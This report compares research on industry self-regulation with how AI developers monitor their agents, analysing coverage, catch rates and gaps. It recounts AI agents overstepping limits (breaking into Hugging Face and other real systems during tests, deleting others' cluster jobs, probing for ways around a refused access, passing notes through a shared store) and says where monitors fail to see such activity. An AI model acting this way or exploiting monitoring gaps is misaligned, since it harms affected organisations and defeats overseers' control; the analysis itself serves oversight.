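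They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body that the political scientist Joseph Rees credited with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The institute had twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet". In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator may not explain all of the difference.

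The chemical industry later added outside checks. According to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old practices with a modern management system and a mandatory security program that included third-party verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective industry programs tend to have clear, impartial evaluation and an outside threat to discipline members. He added that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. That is a good sign for the reform, but it doesn't show that members' emissions then fell faster than other companies'.

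### Putting someone in charge

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examines programs meant to bring more women and Black people into management. It doesn't measure violations, but it compares several kinds of program over three decades. Its outcome also doesn't depend on detection, because a diversity course doesn't affect how women managers are counted.

The researchers used the workforce reports that 708 private workplaces filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002. They also surveyed these workplaces to learn which of seven programs each had adopted and when. They then followed each workplace over time, allowing for changes in its size, its legal troubles, the local labor market and many other factors.

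The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed while a program was in place. The odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it. "No clear change" means the estimate was not statistically significant.

| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
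| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
| Networking groups | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

Committees and full-time staff were the only programs followed by gains for all three groups. The gains were modest in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the estimated share of managers who were white women rose from 23% to 26%, and the share who were Black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

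Kalev and colleagues explain this with an old idea from the sociology of organizations. When a goal is everyone's responsibility but nobody's main responsibility, managers trying to meet production quotas and budgets neglect it. A committee or a full-time officer keeps checking on progress. Training also had a significantly more positive effect on white women in workplaces that had put someone in charge, though for Black women and Black men the difference was too small to be sure of.

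Outside pressure mattered too. Employers with federal contracts had to follow affirmative action rules, but winning a contract did not by itself lead to more diverse management. A government compliance review was followed by an 8% rise in the odds of being in management for both white women and Black men. Lawsuits were followed by gains for white women, Black women and Black men, ranging from 3% for Black men to 15% for white women. Training was followed by gains for white women and Black men at workplaces with federal contracts, and by losses for white and Black women at other workplaces.

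The main worry is that something else, such as an employer's growing commitment to diversity, caused both the committee and the promotions of women. Kalev and colleagues looked for signs of such a cause two and three years before each program began. They also repeated the analysis using only employers that eventually adopted the program, and checked whether the earliest adopters, presumably the most committed, did better. These checks didn't change the main results. But they can't rule out that an employer became more committed at the same time as it set up the committee, and the adoption dates came from people's memories of events that were sometimes decades old.

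These findings complicate Edelman's account of employment law, in which judges deferred to special offices and procedures without asking whether they worked, because some of those offices apparently did. In earlier research, which Kalev and colleagues cite, Edelman and Stephen Petterson found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own but expanded recruitment programs, which did increase it. A judge who gave employers credit just for having a diversity program would have treated a committee and a training course alike.

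### Polluters that reported themselves

Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company that reports its own violation can have some of its penalties reduced or waived if it commits to policing itself from then on. The policy resembles the rule that gives a company a discount only for violations it finds and reports, and it can be used to test whether companies that report their own violations police themselves better.

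Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing generally went on to improve both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators treated disclosure as a sign of good behavior and moved enforcement effort elsewhere, which Toffel and Short thought the results justified.

The 2008 version of the paper was less encouraging about companies with bad records. On average, facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this only at facilities with clean compliance histories, and none at those with more problematic ones.

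Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied hundreds of industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act and found that those with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves. Regulators' behavior also made a difference. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* summarizes the research as showing that watching facilities is more effective than warning them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement backed by penalties.

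These results are in some tension. If companies keep their promises because regulators are watching, and regulators reward the promises by watching less, companies could have less reason to keep them. This doesn't seem to have happened on average, since companies that disclosed violations improved even as regulators watched them less. The danger is greater with a company that has a bad record, which could disclose one carefully chosen violation to reduce scrutiny.

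Fewer inspections also make the results harder to interpret, because they usually lead to fewer recorded violations. The fall in toxic releases is therefore more persuasive than an improved compliance record, since it depends less on an inspector finding something. Van Rooij and Rorie point out that companies tend not to report their worst offenses, so a company's willingness to disclose small violations may be weak evidence of how it would handle a large one.

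### The best case for compliance programs

Defenders of compliance programs can reasonably object that the Responsible Care study measured the wrong thing. The program was partly a response to Bhopal, and two of its six codes covered emergency response and process safety. King and Lenox measured routine emissions because serious accidents are too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. If the program had prevented a single disaster on the scale of Bhopal, that would have been worth far more than a slightly faster fall in routine emissions, but the study would not have detected it.

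The same could be true of monitoring for AI agents. A monitor might stop one catastrophe and have no effect on everyday mistakes. Unfortunately, a company with a useless monitor could make the same argument. Suppose that a company would have a disaster once every 20 years on average without a program, and once every 40 years with a good one. The chance of ten quiet years is then about 61% without the program and 78% with it. An outsider who began by thinking it equally likely that the program was good or useless should, after ten years without a disaster, raise the estimate that it is good from 50% to only 56%. (The accident rates are invented.)

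Members of Responsible Care may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. And if their figures for 1990 were overstated, their slower improvement afterward might only mean that they had fewer easy gains left. King and Lenox raise both possibilities. They also note that toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly 50% over the period, and that members may have helped non-members improve, since members were supposed to check the environmental practices of their suppliers and customers. According to The Duke Chronicle, Lenox mainly credited public pressure and greater efficiency for the industry's progress.

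Averages can also hide programs that work. If half of all programs cut violations by 30% and the other half do nothing, the average reduction is 15%, which a study with noisy data could easily miss. The results on self-policing fit this pattern, since only facilities with clean records improved. Soltes notes that effectiveness is a matter of degree, and that even a program created for show may do a little good.

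This strongly supports well-run programs, but it is a poor reason to reward a company just for having a program, since programs differ enough to make the average misleading.

### What the successful programs had in common

No single feature guaranteed success, but several turn up repeatedly where programs worked and are missing where they didn't.

| Condition | Evidence for it | How strong it is |
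|---|---|---|
| A person or group answers for the results | Kalev and colleagues found gains for all three groups after employers created committees or full-time posts | Moderate. The study followed workplaces for decades, but it measured promotions, not violations |
| Outsiders check | Compliance reviews were followed by more diverse management, and Short and Toffel found that regulators' scrutiny helped companies keep their promises | Moderate. Two different fields agree, but nobody assigned the checks at random |
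| Penalties are possible | Lawsuits were followed by more diverse management, and nuclear companies had a regulator that could shut plants | Fairly weak. The nuclear and chemical industries differed in several ways |
| The company already had a decent record | Facilities with poor records were less likely to keep their promises to the EPA | Moderate, but from a single field |
| Outsiders have data on results | Emissions reports let King and Lenox compare members' claims with their pollution | Weak as a cause of better behavior, but strong as a way to expose a program that isn't working |

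It is hard to say whether checking or punishment matters more. Responsible Care had neither at first, so its disappointing results can't show which matters more. Short and Toffel found that checking on companies works better than warning them, which suggests that a threat does little if nobody is looking. But the companies they studied already faced penalties under the Clean Air Act, so their results don't show that checking would work without penalties.

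Outside checking is the condition most likely to carry over to AI agents, because it acts on the company, and an AI developer's managers have budgets, deadlines and reputations much like those of a chemical company's managers. If AI developers agreed on a voluntary code for monitoring agents, with self-assessment and no penalties, it would look a lot like the original Responsible Care. Developers might find it even easier to appear to comply, because they publish nothing as consistent as the yearly emissions reports that exposed the chemical companies.

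Putting someone in charge would probably help with monitoring AI agents too. Everyone at a developer may sincerely want safe agents, but engineers also have products to finish. A person whose main job is to follow up on what the monitors find, and who has the authority to stop an agent's work, would be harder to ignore than a general policy. That person would need more than a title. The government order that mandated affirmative action plans required the official in charge to have authority, resources and access to top management.

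The disappointing results for diversity training are weak evidence about training AI models, because a diversity course tries to persuade managers who may resent it and soon forget it, whereas training a model changes the model itself. The results are more relevant to the employees who launch agents and review flagged transcripts, and they suggest that showing those employees a yearly presentation on agent safety would probably do little.

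A company's record is harder to use because developers replace their models often, and an agent that behaved well last year may no longer be running. The organization's habits last longer, so how it handled earlier incidents may be a better guide than how often its previous model misbehaved. The EPA results also suggest that a developer with a history of ignoring warnings is a poor candidate for self-policing.

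AI developers could track changes in misconduct better than any of these companies could, because a developer can run its newest monitor over old transcripts, while an employer can't have a new auditor watch what staff did last year. Suppose a developer's monitoring confirms 100 violations per million runs in the spring, and an improved monitor confirms 150 in the fall. If the improved monitor confirms 300 per million when run on the spring transcripts, then the violation rate measured by the same monitor has fallen by half, even though the originally reported rate rose.

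A developer could also run a randomized experiment, giving the same tasks to copies of an agent with and without a new safeguard. Nobody ran such an experiment on chemical plants. The comparison over time works only if the developer has kept the old transcripts and the agents did similar work in both periods. It also assumes that newer agents are no better at hiding what they do. If they are, the improved monitor will miss a larger share of their violations, and behavior will seem to have improved more than it has.

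## How much of the agents' activity is watched

To compare violation rates over time, an outsider also needs to know the coverage, which is the share of all agent activity that any monitor reads. A high coverage figure can be accurate and still leave out the agents most likely to cause trouble, so it means little until the company states which agents, environments and time period the total includes.

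### A percentage of what?

Suppose a developer's agents take 100 million steps a month. Forty million are coding work for employees, 50 million are part of training and testing new models, and 10 million are everything else. The monitor reads every coding step and nothing more. The company can truthfully announce that it monitors 100% of its coding agents' work, although its coverage of all agents is 40%. If training and testing double the next month, total coverage falls to about 27% and the announcement is still true. (The numbers are invented.)

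The percentage of activity that a company reports as monitored can also depend on whether it counts runs, steps or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). One run may contain hundreds of steps, so a monitor that reads a single step from each run has in some sense checked every run, though it has read only a small fraction of the steps.

Reading transcripts costs money, and a company that reads only 5% of them may still cover most of the risky activity if it picks the right 5%. But someone has to decide in advance which activity is safe to ignore. The monitor won't catch a mistake in that decision, because it raises no alerts about activity it never reads.

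### Two banks that watched less than they seemed to

American banks must look for signs of money laundering in their customers' transactions, and large banks use software to do it. TD Bank had such software, but in October 2024 it pleaded guilty to offenses including conspiracy to commit money laundering and agreed to pay the Justice Department and regulators about $3 billion.

According to the Justice Department, TD deliberately excluded many types of transaction from its automated monitoring, including all domestic ACH payments (the electronic transfers that Americans use for wages and bills) and most checks. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023. Better coverage alone might not have stopped them, because branch employees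 saw some of the suspicious cash deposits and a few employees took bribes.

The bank's internal auditors and its regulators repeatedly raised concerns about its transaction monitoring. But monitoring more types of payment would have cost more, and executives enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not supposed to grow from year to year. A customer or investor would still have seen a bank with monitoring software, a compliance staff and a steady supply of alerts.

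Banks also monitor trading for signs of market manipulation, and JPMorgan's failure to monitor some of it looks more like an accident. In March 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined JPMorgan $250 million after finding that it had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues worldwide. The Federal Reserve added about $98 million. In May the Commodity Futures Trading Commission imposed a further $200 million penalty but agreed to offset half of it against the earlier fines.

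The CFTC traced the largest gap to 2014. JPMorgan discovered the problem in 2021, while connecting its systems to a new exchange. The bank had assumed that data straight from an exchange was complete, so nobody had tested whether the surveillance software was receiving all of it. JPMorgan told investors that most of the missing data at the worst-affected venue concerned client orders placed through the bank's connection. It also said it had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market.

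Even the regulators' headline figure of "billions" of unmonitored orders lacks a total to compare it with. The largest trading firms generate enormous numbers of orders, so a reader who doesn't know how many JPMorgan handled can't tell whether its software missed 1% of them or half.

A simple count would have exposed both gaps. A bank can compare the number of payments it has processed with the number of records that reached its monitoring software, and an exchange can do the same with the orders it has received. AI developers could make the same comparison, because their agents run on company computers that can count every token the agents produce, whether or not a monitor reads it. A developer that published the number of tokens produced alongside the number monitored would give outsiders a total that its monitoring team hadn't chosen.

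### OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026 OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, one of the company's most capable models, read everything an agent saw and did, including its chain of thought. The unmonitored traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups, and OpenAI said it was working to monitor that traffic too.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer were not part of this traffic. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, they were working in a research environment for training and evaluating models, and the company's monitoring had focused on coding use, not research workloads.

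Both statements can be true. In March, "coding traffic" meant agents that helped employees write software. An agent taking a cybersecurity test may also write a lot of code, but OpenAI counted it as research. A reader who thought the 99.9% figure applied to all of OpenAI's agents was mistaken, but OpenAI hadn't said how much of its agents' activity was coding traffic, which would have prevented the mistake.

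The research environment had some monitoring. Security software there raised an alert about unusual network activity in June, but network monitoring detects connections between computers, not what an agent is planning. The agents' transcripts might have revealed the trouble sooner. On May 12 an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note for other agents in a shared internal software store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board.

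OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the company already had a tool that could recognize the behavior but wasn't using it where the behavior occurred. The company reached that conclusion about its own tools in hindsight, so it is weaker evidence than an alert at the time would have been.

OpenAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards because a filter that blocks hacking would make a model look less capable than it is. That reason applies much less to offline monitoring, which doesn't affect the test. OpenAI now plans to use more chain-of-thought monitoring on its research agents. A future coverage figure would be more informative if it included those agents.

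### Anthropic's rates by type of traffic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is more detailed, giving separate rates for different kinds of internal traffic. thezvi (2026) reproduces them in shortened form in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One monitor reads only what the model writes, and a second also reads the prompt, meaning everything the model was given at that step. In the table below, a scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

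The last column, calculated from these rates, shows how many times a bad action must occur for the monitor to have a 50% chance of reading at least one instance. If a monitor reads a random share *s* of some type of traffic, and a bad action occurs *m* times in that traffic, this chance is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Bad actions needed for an even chance of reading one |
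|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output only | All | 1 |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 14 |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% | 3 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 347 |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently | 3,466 |

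The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. A monitor would soon read an example of a habit that shows up a few times a day in common coding work, but a habit in the 0.2% category could go unread for months. Monitors can read a bad action without recognizing it, so the real numbers are higher than those in the table.

The table still doesn't give an overall rate, because it doesn't show how much traffic falls into each row. Suppose a company had only two types of traffic and read 25% of one and 0.2% of the other. At those same rates, it would read about 20% of all its traffic if the first type made up four-fifths of the total, but about 5% if the first type made up one-fifth.

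The security blogger's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* cites one combined figure from Anthropic, that roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach the second monitor at some point. This is higher than any of the second monitor's sampling rates, presumably because an agent's prompt at each step repeats much of what it has already done, so a monitor that reads one step also sees many of the earlier ones. The figure covers only agents that run in those scaffolds.

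The rates also apply only to "most internal users". Anthropic leaves out some kinds of non-coding use, although it logs most of that traffic and could search it later. In August, after the unmonitored subagent had deleted other people's cluster jobs, the monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of the company's most sensitive clusters.

These exclusions matter because Anthropic's case for low risk depends on how much activity is monitored. The company argues that a model that misbehaves repeatedly will probably be caught. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary of the report's reasoning, explains that this argument assumes many of the harmful actions occur in monitored activity.

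This argument holds for random sampling, at least when misbehavior is frequent. A 5% sample of everything would catch a habit quickly, and an agent couldn't know which of its steps a monitor would read. The argument fails when a whole category is left out, because *s* is then zero and the monitor will never read a bad action in that category, however often it occurs. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of what the system does not cover, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It omits details of those methods from the public version so that they don't end up in search indexes and training data. thezvi argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of being checked, however harmless it seems. The 0.02% sample of all traffic comes close to this, but Anthropic says it does not apply the sample consistently.

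### Wider coverage, and the tests that it missed

On August 31, about two weeks after the risk report, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". This is probably a real improvement, but "most" could mean 51% or 99%, and the announcement didn't include a new table of rates to compare with the old one.

The same announcement identified a gap that the August table could not have shown. Anthropic had built up its monitoring of agents working for employees, but "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by other organizations. The company watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterward. OpenAI had a very similar gap. Both companies had concentrated on agents doing useful work for staff, while the serious incidents came from agents taking tests.

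*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* places all the cyber incidents behind the company's higher risk rating in the category monitored at 0.2%. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic said the three incidents it reported in July happened in an outside partner's test environment, and AISI's agents ran on AISI's own systems. If these runs were not in Anthropic's internal traffic, no row of the table describes them, and raising the 0.2% rate would not have helped. A full account of coverage would have to include models that partners run on the developer's behalf.

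Anthropic found the three July incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that there had been no other incidents. Readers can't apply the rate to Anthropic's other tests without knowing how the company chose the runs. The rate elsewhere should be lower if it picked the runs most likely to have gone wrong, and might be higher if it could only review tests with good records.

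A company can unintentionally misstate the scope of its own claims. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on April 7 and corrected it three days later to make clear that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The difference matters a lot to an outsider because a strong component doesn't help with traffic that never reaches it.

### Eleven months without the filters

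The largest gap Anthropic has disclosed involved people's conversations with its models, not the activity of agents, but it shows how a safeguard can be missing from a large area without anyone noticing. Since May 2025 Anthropic has released its more capable models with classifiers, filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 these filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

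The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have flagged. Anyone checking the logs would have found no flagged conversations from these platforms, just as if all the contractors had behaved perfectly. JPMorgan's missing orders had stayed hidden in a similar way. Anthropic still had the conversations, so it could examine them later.

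Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors and other users had sent in the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from exercises in which people tried to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

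This is reassuring, but how much depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed. Anthropic also argued that most of the conversations were short, and that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. thezvi is less sure, because someone stuck on one problem might need only one answer.

The gap also undermined an earlier safety claim. In February 2026, with the filters still off, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk that its models would help people make known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed manual vetting of users exempt from the filters as one of the safeguards. But 50,000 contractors were exempt, and the outside vendors that employed them had done the vetting. Anthropic later wrote that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers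 that the filters were meant to stop.

The February assessment had not counted the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August Anthropic corrected the February rating to "low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic also saw an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, because companies check the safeguards they know about in the places they know about, and this failure was in a place the assessment had left out.

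The same report also discloses that filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving AI out of Anthropic's training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models. The company had also repeatedly believed it had found nearly every way a model's chain of thought could leak into the grading of its training, and then found more. For Mythos Preview, the leak affected an estimated 5.1% of the training episodes in the runs the company examined.

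### What an admission of gaps is worth

These admissions don't prove that the monitoring is good, because a company can also learn of a gap by luck or from somebody else. Anthropic found out about the unmonitored subagent because jobs disappeared. An outside tip in April 2026 led it to a few contractors who had obtained unauthorized access to its models, including Mythos Preview. It looked for the July test incidents after OpenAI had disclosed incidents of its own. None of these discoveries is good evidence that Anthropic's monitors would have found the problem unprompted.

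The way a company finds its gaps also affects how many others an outsider should expect. Suppose a company discloses three gaps. There is probably about one more if its checks find three-quarters of all gaps, and about nine more if they find only a quarter. These shares are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the real one. The same disclosure can therefore be good or bad news, and a description of the search that found the gap would help an outsider more than the gap's size.

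Some of Anthropic's discoveries count in favor of its monitoring. The misconfigured sandboxes, for example, had caused no visible damage, so a company could not have found them without a working monitor and saved transcripts to run it on.

The admissions are better evidence of candor. They brought Anthropic bad headlines and demands from Congress, and the company could have kept several of the admissions to itself. A company that accepts those consequences is more likely to be telling the truth in its other statements, including the reassuring ones. But candor is limited evidence, because outsiders see only what the company decided to release. thezvi considered the August report moderately good news only if Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, and the company redacted at least one incident completely.

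Anthropic's admissions should not be held against it in comparison with companies that have admitted nothing. If customers and lawmakers punish only the gaps they hear about, a company does best by not looking for any, which is Garrett and Mitchell's compliance trap. It is fairer to ask what Anthropic did next. Its long-term goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to keep logs of all critical AI development activity and have AI analyze them. That would cover far more than the August system did, but the company would still decide which activity counted as critical, and the contractor platforms show how that decision can go wrong.

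### Google, Meta and xAI

Other developers have disclosed much less. In August The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failures. Google and Meta described their monitoring privately to METR for its early 2026 review, but neither has published a table of rates. xAI was not among the four companies in that review. According to thezvi, its owner, Elon Musk, has said that the company has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Kalev and colleagues found that employers made the clearest progress on diversity when particular people were accountable for it, which gives some reason to doubt xAI's arrangement.

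A member of OpenAI's monitoring team wrote in March that other labs seemed to be behind on resources, coverage and capability. That may be true, but the claim came from a competitor and included no figures.

A company's silence about gaps in its monitoring is weak evidence that it has none. Anthropic and OpenAI both had serious gaps in 2026, even though they published more about their monitoring than their rivals did. There is no obvious reason to think a company that publishes less avoided the same mistakes.

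## How outsiders can judge what a monitor would catch

A monitor can read a transcript and still fail to flag the violation in it. If it does flag the violation, a later filter may discard the flag, or a reviewer may mistake it for a false alarm. The catch rate is the probability that the monitor flags a serious violation, any later filter keeps the flag, and a reviewer sees the violation and recognizes it. Outsiders usually get a figure for one step, or a statement that the monitoring found nothing serious, and rarely the catch rate itself.

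### One good rate out of four

The catch rate is the product of four rates:

catch rate = coverage × flagging × survival × recognition

Each rate applies only to the violations that reach its step. Coverage here means the share of violations that occur in monitored activity. It equals the share of activity that is monitored only if violations are no more common in unmonitored activity. The table follows 1,000 violations through an invented system.

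| Step | Rate | Violations left |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor reads the transcript | 95% | 950 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 760 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 70% | 532 |
| A reviewer recognizes the violation | 90% | 479 |

The catch rate is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.48. If the company publishes only the monitor's 80% flag rate, the figure is accurate, but a reader who takes it for the chance of catching a violation overestimates that chance by two-thirds. The company may also work on the wrong step. Raising the monitor's flag rate to 95% would raise the catch rate to 57%, whereas raising the share of true flags the filter keeps from 70% to 95% would raise it to 65%.

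The filter is usually the step outsiders know least about. Anthropic's filter discards 95% of the flags from one of its monitors, and the company has published one small test of what gets lost. According to Anthropic's April update, staff planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the filter let four through. That is encouraging, but with only five cases, the true share of such transcripts it lets through could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic ran no similar test on the filter behind its other monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many violations they lose. It is also uncertain whether reviewers will recognize the violations that reach them, since Anthropic's reviewers have wrongly dismissed warnings about training environments.

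A monitor's flagging rate depends on the test. The Anthropic monitor that reads only a model's output flagged 96% of one set of test conversations but 72% of another set, which consisted of single outputs with artificial reasoning. Anthropic published both figures, but a company that wanted to look good could have published only the first.

A low detection rate for single outputs can also make a monitor look worse than it is, because an agent's run has many steps and the monitor may get several chances to flag a problem. If it flags 72% of suspicious outputs and a run contains three, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.28³, or about 98%. But this assumes that the misses are independent. If the monitor misses the first output because it misclassifies what the agent is doing, it will probably miss the others too.

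An average catch rate can hide how poorly a monitor detects the violations that matter most. A monitor that catches 90% of clumsy violations and 6% of careful ones has a catch rate of 48% if the two kinds are equally common. Outsiders worried about accidents could find that monitor acceptable, but those worried about an agent deliberately sabotaging safety research would not.

### What finding nothing proves

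Suppose a company reports that its monitoring found no serious violations last year. The catch rate determines how many the monitoring could plausibly have missed.

Let *V* be the expected number of serious violations in a year and *r* the catch rate. If the system misses each violation independently, it will catch *Vr* of them on average, and the chance that it catches none is e^(−*Vr*). That chance falls to 5% when *Vr* is about 3. So at 95% confidence, finding nothing in a year is consistent with an expected number of violations up to about 3/*r*.

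At the catch rate of 0.48 from the table, the limit is about 6 violations. At a catch rate of 0.05 it is about 60. (These are limits on the average number to expect. The limits on the number that actually happened are a little lower, at 4 and 58.)

This calculation doesn't use the number of transcripts the monitor read. If two companies' monitors have the same catch rate, they could have missed the same number of violations, even if one read 50 million transcripts and the other read 50,000. The volume does affect how rare the missed violations must be, since 6 in 50 million is a far lower rate than 6 in 50,000. A lower rate helps if the worry is everyday carelessness, but much less if a single violation, such as the theft of a model's weights, would be a disaster.

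The limit on how many violations could have gone undetected disappears if all the misses share one cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the monitor can't detect some type of violation at all. Then the chance of finding none of that type is at least 20%, however many there are. Because that chance never falls to 5%, finding none can't rule out even a million violations at 95% confidence.

In practice, misses often share a cause. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, every miss came from one setting that switched off the filters. Anthropic also reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. It later explained that its search for tests with possible internet access had overlooked a whole set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. Reading the 141,000 runs more carefully would not have uncovered that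 incident, because it wasn't among them.

Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is better evidence than a search that found nothing, because the four known incidents tested whether the search worked. But a search that finds four out of four could still have a catch rate as low as 47%, in which case it could have missed about six more incidents. The staff who designed the search also knew what the four incidents looked like, and all four came from tests built by the same partner. The result is therefore most reassuring about similar incidents, and it doesn't cover violations that don't involve the internet.

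A company that knows its catch rate can estimate how many violations occurred in total. If it confirms 12 violations and catches 48%, its best estimate is 25. When AISI counted attempts by AI models to cheat on its tests, it checked its monitor against examples that people had found by hand, warned that the monitor might still miss some, and described its counts as lower bounds. A company that finds no violations could likewise describe zero as a lower bound.

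### OpenAI's five months without a severe alert

OpenAI published a result of this kind in March 2026. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the company had monitored tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as an agent coherently scheming against the company.

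The tens of millions of sessions don't limit how many severe cases the monitor could have missed. There could have been about six severe cases in the five months if its catch rate for them was 48%, or about 60 if it was 5%. OpenAI didn't know which rate was closer, and acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in open-ended real work. The monitor also rates the severity of what it finds, so a severe violation wrongly rated moderate would be among the 1,000 unless a reviewer corrected the rating.

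Even the best case applies only to the traffic the monitor read. This monitor did not cover the research environment behind the Hugging Face break-in, so its catch rate *r* there was zero, and 3/*r* has no upper limit.

The 1,000 moderate alerts are also hard to interpret, because many came from employees who were deliberately testing the system, so the number of real violations is smaller. But those tests could help show how often the monitor catches an attempt. For example, if employees had made 700 attempts and 600 had triggered alerts (both numbers are invented), the monitor would have flagged about 86% of attempts of that kind. A company that reports planned attempts separately from real incidents, and says how many attempts it made, gives outsiders much more information than a combined total would.

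OpenAI's strongest claim was that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported on their own. The value of that claim depends partly on how many cases there were. A monitor that flags all three of three reported cases could still flag as few as 37% of such cases overall, while one that flags all 30 of 30 probably flags at least 90%.

Those calculations treat the reported cases as typical, which they probably aren't. Suppose there are 100 violations, 50 obvious and 50 hidden. The monitor flags all the obvious ones and none of the hidden ones, and employees report only some of the obvious ones. The monitor has flagged everything employees reported but missed half of all violations. This example illustrates GovAI's objection, which collecting more reports doesn't resolve.

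The monitor did find problems that employees had not reported, including an agent that was refused access and kept looking for ways around the restriction. OpenAI traced that behavior to the wording of its own instructions and changed them. A company that never read its alerts would struggle to give such a specific account. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that the monitor catches some real misbehavior and that somebody reads the alerts, but weak evidence that no severe misbehavior happened.

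### What GovAI wants companies to publish

In a 2026 study of offline monitoring, the research organization GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge the overall effectiveness of Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring from what each company had published. Both companies test their monitors with what GovAI calls synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the harmful actions that a misaligned agent (one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend) might take. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged these attacks, but not how often the attacks reached a person. OpenAI relied on the comparison with employees' reports. As far as GovAI knew, no other company had published anything about its offline monitoring.

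The study made five recommendations to companies:

1. Report the share of model outputs that monitors read, for each type of use.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human reviewers.
3. Report the share of those that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks that a company might face.

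The first three would let an outsider calculate the catch rate. The second combines flagging and survival, so the company in the table would report 95%, 56% and 90%, which again multiply to 48%. Anthropic's test with five planted transcripts is a small exception to GovAI's criticism, because it did measure survival for one monitor. But Anthropic says it did not run adversarial transcripts through the whole pipeline.

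The recommendation on timing matters because a catch rate doesn't measure how quickly violations are caught. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August. A system that caught every violation seven months late would score 100%, but by then it could only help people understand the damage. OpenAI's monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end, which leaves a much better chance of undoing what an agent did, but may still be too slow if the agent has already sent data outside the company.

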